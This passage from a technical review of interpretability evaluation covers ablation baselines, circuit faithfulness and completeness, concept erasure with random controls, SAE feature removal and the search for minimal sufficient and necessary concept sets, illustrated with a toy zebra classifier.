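Instead of setting a concept's score to zero, an experimenter can replace it with the mean score or one resampled from another image, but neither reliably represents the concept's absence. If half of all images are striped and score 2 for stripes, and the rest score 0, the mean is 1, a score no image has. A resampled score does occur in some image, but that image may also be striped, and the score may be unrealistic in combination with the rest of the representation.

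The choice also affects how complete a circuit looks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the measure

completeness = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

where 0 is best, because it means that nothing useful remains outside the circuit. Suppose the full model scores 10 and the model without the circuit scores 5. If ablating everything leaves a score of 4, completeness is 1/6. If it leaves 0, completeness is 1/2, and the same circuit looks much less complete.

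Miller and colleagues give a cleaner example with a tiny transformer built from a known program to report what share of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information but resampling preserves it, so the connection is essential under zeroing and irrelevant under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to define the true circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly. Earlier researchers had concluded that these methods missed parts of the circuit, but they had compared the results of methods that used resampling with a circuit that assumed zeroing.

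They found similar sensitivity in GPT-2. The original study of the circuit that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. Other reasonable choices of ablation gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Resampling between similar inputs can also hide part of a mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and looked for the parts that track whether a variable is a set or a string. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the variable's type. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the variable's name intact, so the part of the model that copies the name looks irrelevant. Replacing activations with their mean over the general training data removes the name and reveals that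 part. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer mean ablation, which gave much more complete circuits.

One reply to the worry about unrealistic activations is that they should harm a model far more often than help it, so a circuit that works despite them has passed a harder test. This is a good defence of sufficiency tests, but it makes necessity tests less convincing. In a necessity test, harm counts as evidence that the model needs the removed concept, so harm caused by unrealistic activations can be mistaken for that evidence.

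### Realistic inputs and random directions

Counterfactual inputs, such as a realistic version of a zebra photograph without the stripes, avoid some of these problems because they are close to the inputs the model receives in use. But the new version may differ from the original in other ways, as with Bjøru and colleagues' images with grey hair, which were of poorer quality. Realistic inputs are also little help when a test needs to remove almost everything.

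Another safeguard is to remove random directions as well and compare the effects. If erasing "striped" changes the output no more often than erasing a random direction, the effect probably isn't specific to stripes. Belrose and colleagues ran this check while erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. They measured how badly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

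| Edit | LLaMA 13B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.84 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier erasure method | 3.26 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so the large effect of LEACE isn't due merely to removing some directions. SAL targets the same information but does even more harm, so it passes the same check. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL also damages other useful features, and that they would have overstated how much the models rely on parts of speech if they had used it alone. Comparison with random directions can't detect this kind of damage, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap much with the features near the concept.

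The control must also remove as many directions as the method it is compared with. INLP, another earlier method, removed 360 dimensions from the language model BERT and still didn't fully erase parts of speech, whereas LEACE removed 17. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods would lead researchers to different conclusions about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. The control removed 18 random directions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP.

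Outperforming random removals is also fairly easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

The Pythia results suggest that even LEACE does more than remove information. A model that predicted from word frequency alone, without using the preceding text, could reach 2.66, but the edited model did worse, at 3.20. The edit must have caused errors in the later layers as well as depriving them of part-of-speech information, as one would expect from Kumar and Ahuja's objection about unrealistic representations.

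## What tests of keeping and removing concepts have found

Although erasure is imperfect, researchers widely use it to test explanations of image classifiers and language models. With image classifiers, they usually remove concepts one after another in order of importance, which tests the importance assigned to each concept as well as the choice of concepts.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, an evaluator removes the most important concept from the representation, then the next, and records the model's accuracy after each step. If the concepts are ranked correctly, accuracy should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from a blank representation and restores the concepts in the same order, so accuracy should rise quickly. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) scores the curves by the area above the deletion curve and the area below the insertion curve.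 Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

The zebra classifier, which requires stripes and at least one of hooves or mane, gives a small example. Take three zebra photographs, one with all three concepts, one without a mane and one without hooves. Three explanations rank the concepts differently:

| Order of importance | Accuracy during deletion | Deletion score | Accuracy during insertion | Insertion score |
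|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes, hooves, mane | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 2/3, 1 | 0.39 |
| hooves, stripes, mane | 1, 2/3, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0, 0, 2/3, 1 | 0.39 |
| hooves, mane, stripes | 1, 2/3, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 |

In the first row, removing the stripes lowers accuracy from 1 to 0. Each step is a third of the horizontal axis, so the area below the deletion curve is 1/3 × (1 + 0)/2 = 1/6, and the area above it is 5/6.

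The first two orders get the same insertion score and the last two get the same deletion score, so both scores are worth reporting. The best possible insertion score here is only 0.39, because the classifier needs two concepts before it outputs "zebra". The same score might be poor for another model.

FACE is a variant of the factorisation used in ICE and CRAFT, where a small rebuilding error can still change the prediction. For one set of train photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly, it was right on only 40% once CRAFT had rebuilt their representations. FACE therefore minimises

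½ × (rebuilding error)² + λ × KL(p‖q)

where p and q are the classifier's probabilities before and after rebuilding. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match, and λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts.

Bhusal and colleagues gave each method 25 concepts and tested them on images that the classifier, a ResNet-34, had labelled correctly. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score:

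| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 0.908, 0.484 | 0.932, 0.752 | 0.969, 0.891 |
| COCO (everyday scenes), 5 classes | 0.883, 0.632 | 0.861, 0.691 | 0.971, 0.894 |
| CelebA (celebrities), 4 classes | 0.910, 0.365 | 0.953, 0.604 | 0.971, 0.635 |

FACE scores best in every comparison, although on CelebA its lead over CRAFT is no larger than the variation between runs. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that deletion scores are low on CelebA because the classifier has only four classes. It must still assign one of the four labels to a blank representation, so it may label about a quarter of the images correctly even after every concept is removed. If so, no method could score much above 0.75.

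The insertion test somewhat favours FACE, because an insertion curve ends at the fully rebuilt representation and FACE is trained to make predictions from that representation match the originals. The deletion results are stronger evidence, but neither score penalises a concept that just duplicates the class, so Kumar and Ahuja's "perfect" explanation, which has a single concept per class, would do very well on both. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a study with readers, so it is unclear whether FACE's concepts are as recognisable as CRAFT's. The two methods' concepts can differ considerably. For a class of rabbit photographs, CRAFT's top concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body.

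### How many units a circuit needs

In language models, most such tests concern circuits made of attention heads, neurons or SAE features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* evaluates them with two ratios from earlier work by Marks and colleagues on circuits of SAE features. One is the completeness ratio from the discussion of ablation. The other has the same form, but with the circuit's score alone in place of the score without it:

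faithfulness = (circuit's score alone − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness because it can do the task alone, and near 0 on completeness because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Faithfulness here measures what is called sufficiency for concept sets, and completeness measures necessity.

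Suppose the task is to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with the correct verb, and the score is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". The full model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.8, the model without the circuit 1.2, and the fully ablated model 1. Faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95, and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. If the model had a backup mechanism outside the circuit and scored 4 without the circuit, completeness would be 0.75, but faithfulness would still be 0.95.

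On four tasks of this kind, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to the ideal on both ratios. That is about as few units as a circuit of SAE features needs, which is surprising because researchers adopted SAEs partly in the belief that neurons were too entangled to give small circuits. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which already mix the activity of many neurons, and circuits of those units had to be about 100 times larger. The result also depended on how the neurons were chosen. With the usual method, they still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features.

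Two hundred neurons are a lot to read, even if they are few for a model with hundreds of thousands. There are even more connections between them, and it took about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but no intervention on the "state" group changed it. This is good evidence about those 23 neurons, but it leaves most of the circuit unexplained.

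Scores also depend on what an evaluator counts as part of the circuit. Search methods often select individual connections, but many evaluations then keep every outgoing connection of each component involved. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high faithfulness score may therefore come from testing a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

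### Removing a single feature

Researchers often describe an SAE feature by the inputs that activate it, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to one word and its variants. These features are a simple case with a clear expected effect, since removing the feature for a word should make the model less likely to produce that word.

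They subtracted each feature's contribution from the representation wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and measured the change in the word's logit. For comparison, they removed random features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two. The logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers:

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant fall | Words that roughly kept their rank |
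|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

For the last column, Cho and colleagues read a ranking of possible next words directly from the edited layer and counted how often the word's rank stayed within twice its original value. With LlamaScope, the rank nearly always stayed within that limit. They conclude that other features can replace the missing one, but removing a feature that contributed little to begin with would give the same result.

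The tests show that most of these features contribute to producing their word. This is a weaker claim than "causally necessary", because removing a necessary set has to change the output. Removing the features for content nouns, which made up about half of the total, lowered the word's logit by only 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, that multiplies the word's odds by about 0.94. The effect was larger for number features, at 0.522.

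The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. Removing one from a late layer affected the output directly, and on Gemma-2-2B the damage was 13 to 30 times greater than in early layers. Removing one from an early layer mainly disrupted the layers that followed. An evaluator who looks only at the final logit could therefore underestimate early features.

The results also depend on the choice of SAE. For Gemma-3-1B, 9 of 26 layers passed with one SAE family and 18 of 25 with another. LlamaScope is harder to compare with the other families because, in these full-depth tests, it was the only family used on the Llama-based models and was not used on Gemma, so some of the difference may come from the models.

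### Features shared by reasoning and answers

The same kind of removal can test whether a language model's written reasoning has anything to do with its answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, the researchers took the run in which the model answers directly, removed the SAE features that were also active when it answered after writing out its reasoning, and measured

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

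They did this for five models on four sets of questions, using only cases where the direct and the reasoned answer agreed.

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially. Removing the same number of random features active in only one of the runs did almost nothing, even when the researchers matched the size of the edit. The shared features accounted for nearly all of the effect of removing every active feature (96% for Qwen3-8B and 90% for Qwen3-1.7B on one set of logic questions).

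Yet the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Δp depends on which of the shared features the answer relies on, and overlap doesn't measure that. Two runs might share many features for the question's topic and format without sharing the few that decide the answer.

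It is less clear that features matter because they are shared. When the researchers instead removed the same number of the most active features, the effect was slightly larger. They take the small gap as a sign that reuse in reasoning matters about as much as activation strength. But strongly active features are probably more likely to appear in both runs, so the two sets may contain mostly the same features.

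The effect also varied by layer, usually peaking in the later half of the model but before the final layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so the result of a single-layer test could depend heavily on which layer was chosen. Changing the SAE's width or sparsity made less difference, and results for individual examples correlated above 0.8 across these changes. This doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues, because they compared SAEs from different families.

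A large Δp means that two ways of reaching an answer rely on shared features. The written reasoning may not mention those features, so it can still be unfaithful.

### Sufficient but seldom necessary

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested necessity and sufficiency on the same examples. They showed national flags to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and asked for each country's capital. To answer, a model has to identify the country from the flag, then the capital from the country. Huang and Wang kept the cases where the model was right with the flag and wrong with a plain grey image.

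To test necessity, they replaced the part of the flag run's representation that encodes the country with the corresponding part from the grey-image run, and checked whether the answer became wrong. To test sufficiency, they copied the country part from the flag run into the grey-image run and checked whether the answer became right.

With the largest set of directions for the country, the country part was enough for Qwen3-VL-8B to recover the right capital in about 85% of cases, but it was both necessary and sufficient in only 15%. In roughly 70% of cases, then, it was sufficient, but the model could also produce the answer without it. Redundancy would produce this pattern. The model may go straight from the flag to the capital, or it may encode the country partly in directions that the researchers didn't select.

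Huang and Wang selected the directions in two ways. One used words for the country, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and translations. The other added whichever vocabulary directions best rebuilt the representation, which for Canada included "maple" but also fragments such as ".c". The word-based directions rarely recovered the capital. In one example, exchanging the direction for "Canada" with the one for "Australia" made the model name Australia as the country but still give Ottawa as the capital. Exchanging 25 directions chosen by the second method for each country changed the capital to Canberra. The directions that are easiest to name may therefore be a small part of what the model uses.

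Swapping one country for another also changed the model's answers far more often than erasing a country did. Replacing five directions per country with another country's values redirected nearly every answer about the capital, whereas replacing 35 with values from a grey image disrupted only a small minority. This is probably because the swapped-in concept overrides the model's backup information, which can still affect the answer after an erasure. Testing an explanation only by swapping concepts could therefore easily overstate how necessary those concepts are.

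Across nine models from three families, the necessity rate fell as models grew. Sufficiency rose with size in two families and fell in the third. Necessity may have fallen because larger models have more backups, but the test used 25 directions for every model, and these may cover less of what a larger model encodes about a country. The test also used only 50 flag icons as images, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary photographs.

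### Consistency and specificity

We may learn little about a task from a circuit that passes both tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning mostly the same units matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. Consistency is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy loss from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

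The results depended on the size of the units. Large components are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and the two columns come from two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Measure and unit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, large components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency, single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from own circuit, large components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
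| Extra loss from own circuit, single neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same large components recur across examples, but also across tasks. Ablating the circuit for addition harms another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks, so the shared components are probably ones the model needs for almost anything. Circuits made of neurons, by contrast, are specific to a task but cover only a small fraction of what matters in any one example.

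Li and Subramani tested SAE features in one model, Gemma-2-2B. The features behaved much like neurons and were only slightly more consistent.

The two methods also disagreed about which components mattered. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. With large components, you could therefore infer more about a circuit from the method than from the task.

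However, different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, just as {stripes, hooves} and {stripes, mane} can both be correct explanations of the same zebra photograph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five models for a single task, repeating a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, under conditions that deliberately differed only in how common the tokens were. The circuits differed visibly, but each worked about as well on the other conditions' tokens. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did distinguish the two rules' circuits.

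### Random sets as controls

Like the erasure tests with random directions, most of these studies use random sets of equal size as controls. Li and Subramani build the comparison into their measure:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally scores 90%, but 70% with a random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.9 = 0.56. Without the random control, it would be (0.9 − 0.2)/0.9 = 0.78.

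Random control sets should at least be the same size as the set being tested, but matching size is not enough. Many features are inactive on a given input, so removing them has no effect, and a set of active features will beat a random one almost automatically. Cho and colleagues therefore matched the strength of activation, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* matched the size of the edit, and Li and Subramani matched the type of component. Even with component type matched, Li and Subramani's circuits for most tasks clearly beat random sets but did little or no more damage than circuits for unrelated tasks. When a claim is about one specific task, the circuit for another task is therefore a better control than a random set.

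### Testing the measures themselves

Controls can reveal a bad explanation, but the measure itself may also be faulty. Li and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test should give consistent results (reliability) and measure what it is supposed to (validity). They applied seven measures of faithfulness to 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

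For reliability, they split the text into ten batches and checked whether a measure scored the concepts consistently from batch to batch. They used Cronbach's alpha,

α = [J / (J − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the variances of the batch scores) / (variance of the total score)]

where J is the number of batches and the variances are taken across concepts. If the batches agree, their scores rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate batches do, and α approaches 1. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9, a common standard. It is less strict than it sounds, because with ten equally variable batches an average correlation of about 0.47 between them is enough.

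Six of the seven measures passed. The seventh, which takes the slope of the model's training loss along the concept, failed, and Li and colleagues suspect it is unstable because of the way training ties gradients to the loss. A widely used measure of readability, in which a language model describes a concept and then predicts where that concept will be active, failed a simpler test because running it twice gave noticeably different scores.

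Validity is harder to establish without a ground truth. Li and colleagues could check only whether measures of faithfulness agreed with one another and differed from measures of readability. The six remaining measures passed this limited test, agreeing moderately with one another and only weakly with measures of readability. But measures can agree because they share a flaw, such as using an edit that damages neighbouring concepts.

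Later work tests more directly whether a feature's score predicts what happens when someone intervenes on that feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines the scores used to find relevant SAE features. These scores usually measure how a feature's activity varies with the output across ordinary text. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

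Guo and colleagues prove that observation alone generally can't show which concepts a model uses. Suppose hooves and mane always appear together in the available images. One model uses only the hooves and another only the mane, but both give the same output on every image. Any score computed from those images and outputs is therefore the same for both models. Removing the hooves would affect only the first model.

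One study compared two ways of predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability, across four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions from a linear fit to observed activity had the right sign in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing. This is probably in part because the fit uses only the last position in the text and so predicts no change for features active elsewhere. Multiplying the edit by the slope of the model's output gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases.

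This supports using slopes to choose which features to test, as long as the calculation also accounts for how far the edit moves the representation. Two of the measures that passed Li and colleagues' reliability test use the slope alone, which may partly explain why they agreed only moderately with measures based on full removal. But Guo and colleagues removed one feature at a time, and slopes can miss backups for the same reason that single deletions do.

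## Finding the smallest sufficient and necessary concept sets

Most removal tests start with a set of features that someone has already chosen. Canizales and colleagues instead search for abductive explanations (minimal sufficient sets) and contrastive explanations (minimal necessary sets). *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "sufficient reasons" and "necessary reasons" among their other names.

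### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A sufficient set of concepts can be subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it is sufficient, without being the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a classifier adds 5 points for a trunk, 3 for large ears and 2 for tusks, and outputs "elephant" if the total is at least 5. For a photograph that shows all three, {trunk} and {ears, tusks} are both abductive explanations. Neither ears nor tusks would be enough alone, so {ears, tusks} is subset-minimal, but {trunk} contains fewer concepts.

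Canizales and colleagues look for subset-minimal sets, which are much easier to find. One can start with every concept and try to drop each in turn, putting it back only if the output changes. The set this finds depends on the order. Trying to drop the trunk first leads to {ears, tusks}, and trying it last leads to {trunk}.

### Checking a set in one run

There are too many combinations of the other concepts to test a set against each one, so the search assumes monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the model's output if it already matches the original. If the output stays the same in a single run with all the other concepts erased, it must also stay the same for every other combination, because we can reach each one by restoring concepts one at a time.

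Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts to common abductive explanations that had passed the single run. The output stayed the same in 99% of tests for lakes that VGG19 misclassified as pasture, but in only 53% for rivers that ResNet18 misclassified as annual crops. The figure was below 80% in five of the eight groups of images they could test. They regard this as probabilistic support for the assumption. That seems to overstate the evidence, because a set is not sufficient under the full definition if restoring a few random concepts changes the output.

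For contrastive explanations, they prove that the single run gives the right answer even without monotonicity. If erasing only some of a necessary set's concepts changes the output, those concepts already form a smaller necessary set. So in a minimal necessary set, only erasing all the concepts can change the output.

However, the proof covers the definition but not every step of the search. Suppose a model classifies images by whether they contain an odd number of concepts, and an image contains three. Erasing one concept or all three changes the output, but erasing two does not. A search that starts with all three in the set to erase, and tries to remove one from the set at a time, will therefore stop at three, even though erasing any single concept is enough.

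### How each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

We can check this on the zebra classifier, whose contrastive explanations are {stripes} and {hooves, mane}. A set that hits both must contain stripes and at least one of hooves or mane, which gives the two abductive explanations, {stripes, hooves} and {stripes, mane}. We can hit both of those with stripes alone or with hooves and mane together, which gives back the two contrastive explanations. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) works through a three-rule classifier whose sets follow the same pattern as the elephant's, where the contrastive explanations are {trunk, ears} and {trunk, tusks}.

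This follows because a set is sufficient exactly when its complement is not necessary. The complement is necessary exactly when it contains a whole contrastive explanation, which the set therefore does not hit. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on model-based diagnosis, which infers the faulty parts of a system from its behaviour.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. A concept in neither list is irrelevant to the output for that image. It also follows that a concept appears in every abductive explanation exactly when it is a contrastive explanation by itself, as stripes are.

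### Three search algorithms

The simplest algorithm, NaiveEnum, tests each concept alone, then every pair, and so on, skipping any set that contains an explanation it has already found. With 300 concepts, there are 45,150 sets of one or two and about 4.5 million sets of three, so Canizales and colleagues stop at two.

XpEnum, which they adapted from earlier work on input features, uses the duality to decide what to test next. In each round it picks a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, avoiding any set that contains a known abductive explanation. It keeps only those concepts and runs the head. If the output survives, it shrinks the kept set to an abductive explanation. If the output changes, it shrinks the erased set to a contrastive one. On the zebra photograph, the search could go like this:

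| Concepts kept | Output | Explanation found after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| none | not zebra | contrastive: {hooves, mane} |
| hooves | not zebra | contrastive: {stripes} |
| stripes, hooves | zebra | abductive: {stripes, hooves} |
| stripes, mane | zebra | abductive: {stripes, mane} |

Every remaining hitting set contains one of the two abductive explanations, so the search is complete. With hundreds of concepts, the search rarely finishes, and Canizales and colleagues stop it after 250 rounds.

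Similar images often share explanations, so XpSatEnum reuses them. It collects all the explanations XpEnum found for a group of images, tests each one on every other image in the group, and shrinks those that pass.

### Hundreds of explanations per image

Canizales and colleagues explained five models: CLIP used directly as a classifier, with a vocabulary of 150 concepts; two versions of ResNet18, with 300 concepts; and two of VGG19, with 200. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. Each explanation covered a group of up to 700 images with the same true label and the same kind of prediction, such as cars that the model had recognised.

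The table gives the average number of explanations per image with orthogonal erasure, abductive first and contrastive second:

| Group of images | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, recognised (ResNet18) | 43, 8 | 548, 1,602 | 216, 4 |
| Trucks, misclassified (ResNet18) | 29, 7 | 88, 46 | 614, 401 |
| Cats, recognised (VGG19) | 63, 7 | 714, 337 | 167, 48 |
| Lakes, classified as pasture (VGG19) | 195, 52 | 10,234, 665 | 4, 465 |

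These counts cover only the explanations each search found within its limits, so the true totals may be higher. For the trucks, NaiveEnum found seven times as many abductive explanations as XpSatEnum, even though it searched only sets of one or two concepts. LEACE needs a new calculation for each combination of erased concepts, so searches using it often reached the ten-hour limit and found almost no abductive explanations.

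In all four groups, five or fewer explanations were still enough to cover every image with at least one erasure method, and ten or fewer were enough with the next best. An explanation covers an image if the search found it for that image and its concept scores have the same signs. For frogs recognised by CLIP, {reptile} alone was an abductive explanation for 94% of images. The most frequent explanations also tended to be the same in both halves when Canizales and colleagues split a group in two, so they don't just reflect a few unusual images.

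Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. Canizales and colleagues conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary, but the comparison favours short sets because abductive explanations must be minimal. If {taxi} explains 86% of the cars, a longer explanation that includes "taxi" can cover at most the other 14%, since "taxi" alone is enough for the rest. The searches also examined short sets much more thoroughly.

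### Excluded images and the detour through CLIP

The coverage figures for "all images" include only those left after two exclusions. Canizales and colleagues exclude an image if erasing the entire vocabulary doesn't change its prediction, since the vocabulary then can't explain it. They also exclude an image if SpLiCE-style rebuilding changes its prediction before any concept is removed. For CLIP on RIVAL10, they chose 150 concepts because at least 75% of images then passed with each erasure method. An image had to pass with every method to be included, so more than a quarter could be missing.

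For ResNet18 and VGG19, the concept vectors also come from CLIP's text encoder, so a linear map first converts the model's representation into CLIP's space, where the concept is erased, and another map converts it back. To check these maps, Canizales and colleagues learned separate concept vectors from labelled images in the original models. In one test on images with wheels, the wheel score fell only from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased "wheels", and to 0.84 when they erased "ears" instead. For VGG19, just mapping the representation to CLIP and back lowered a score for horns from 0.99 to 0.44. Erasing a concept completely in CLIP's space can therefore leave much of it in the original model, and a change in output may come partly from the maps.

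Some explanations also use concepts that seem unrelated to the pictures. For satellite pictures of annual crops, {fairy} and {coal} were among CLIP's five most widely applicable explanations. With VGG19, {modest} was an abductive explanation for 96% of such pictures and {ghost} for 86%. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as evidence that a model reasons badly, though they suspect that VGG19's irrelevant concepts are partly due to its poor maps.

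The vocabulary is probably part of the problem too. It came from captions of everyday photographs, minus words too similar to the class names. The vector for "fairy" may overlap with whatever CLIP uses to recognise fields from above, with no better word available. CLIP needs no map to another model's space, so a bad map can't explain why "fairy" appears in its results. Testing random vectors in place of concept vectors would help show whether the names mean anything here.

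Even sensible explanations can be hard to interpret. In another experiment, Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the concepts in contrastive explanations from the pictures, such as the sea and freight around a ship. The models still gave 96% of the edited images their original class. The removed concepts kept positive scores, presumably because the encoder inferred them from the rest of the picture. "Sea is necessary" is therefore a claim about a direction in the representation. A reader would naturally think it means that the model needs water in the photograph to choose that class, which would usually be false.

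### Showing one set out of many

A reader who sees only one set could be misled even if every set were correct. For the cars, {taxi} was an abductive explanation for 86% of images and {flight}, with a negative score, for 88%, so both must apply to at least 74%. A reader would probably conclude from {taxi} alone that the model looked for features of a taxi, and from {flight} alone that it ruled out things that fly. Either set is sufficient for these images, but a reader shown only one would not learn that the other is too.

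This also helps explain why contrastive explanations can be long. If several concepts are each sufficient, a necessary set has to contain all of them. For the same cars, the most common contrastive explanation with orthogonal erasure had six concepts and covered only 19% of images. With LEACE, {civic} alone covered 88%, so the length of an explanation can depend on the erasure method.

A simple model can have many minimal sets. Suppose an output requires any five of ten concepts, and an image shows all ten. The output then has 252 abductive explanations and 210 contrastive ones, which all follow from the rule "any five of these ten". A list of the most common sets would not show this rule.

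Having hundreds of sets to choose from also makes it easy to pick a flattering one, since some will probably look reasonable even if others show that the model relies on irrelevant features. Canizales and colleagues choose the sets that cover the most images, which at least prevents them from picking sets by how reasonable they look. This works for studying a group of images, but it can hide what was unusual about one of them.

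For a single image, the duality offers a better summary because a reader could see which concepts appear in every abductive explanation, in only some, or in none. For the zebra photograph, stripes are indispensable, while hooves and mane can replace each other. This works only if the search finds every abductive explanation, since a concept that seems indispensable may be absent from one the search missed.

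### Proofs of sufficiency and their cost

The single-run test erases the other concepts by setting them to fixed values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) calls sufficiency under this kind of test "baseline", and distinguishes it from "robust" and "probabilistic" sufficiency. Robust sufficiency requires the output to stay the same for all values of the other features within some range, and probabilistic sufficiency requires it to stay the same with high probability when those values are random.

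Finding the smallest sufficient set is provably intractable for neural networks in general. For baseline sufficiency the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Robust sufficiency (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) and probabilistic sufficiency (NP^PP-hard) are harder still. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. With n features, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a baseline sufficient set no more than n^0.99 times the smallest size. For 300 concepts that factor is about 283, so the guarantee would be almost worthless even if it could be met.

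Monotonicity makes checking a set fast, but finding the smallest one is still hard because a monotonic network can encode the smallest hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and some models are much easier.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study models that add up a separate contribution from each input feature. They measure how far each feature could push the total towards the other class, rank the features by this amount, and keep just enough of the top ones that the rest cannot change the output. A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, checks the result. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest sets had 4.0 features on average. Dropping features one at a time gave subset-minimal sets of about 16, so a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Replacing the proofs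 with 1,000 sampled values per feature gave smaller sets on two credit datasets, but at most 31% of those were sufficient.

The same idea should help with concepts. In orthogonal erasure, each erased concept subtracts a fixed vector from the representation. If the head is a single linear layer, erasing a concept changes the gap between two classes' logits by a fixed amount, and these changes add up. To check a set against every combination of erased concepts outside it, we can add up, for each rival class, only the changes that favour that class. If no rival overtakes the original class, the set is sufficient. This check doesn't assume monotonicity.

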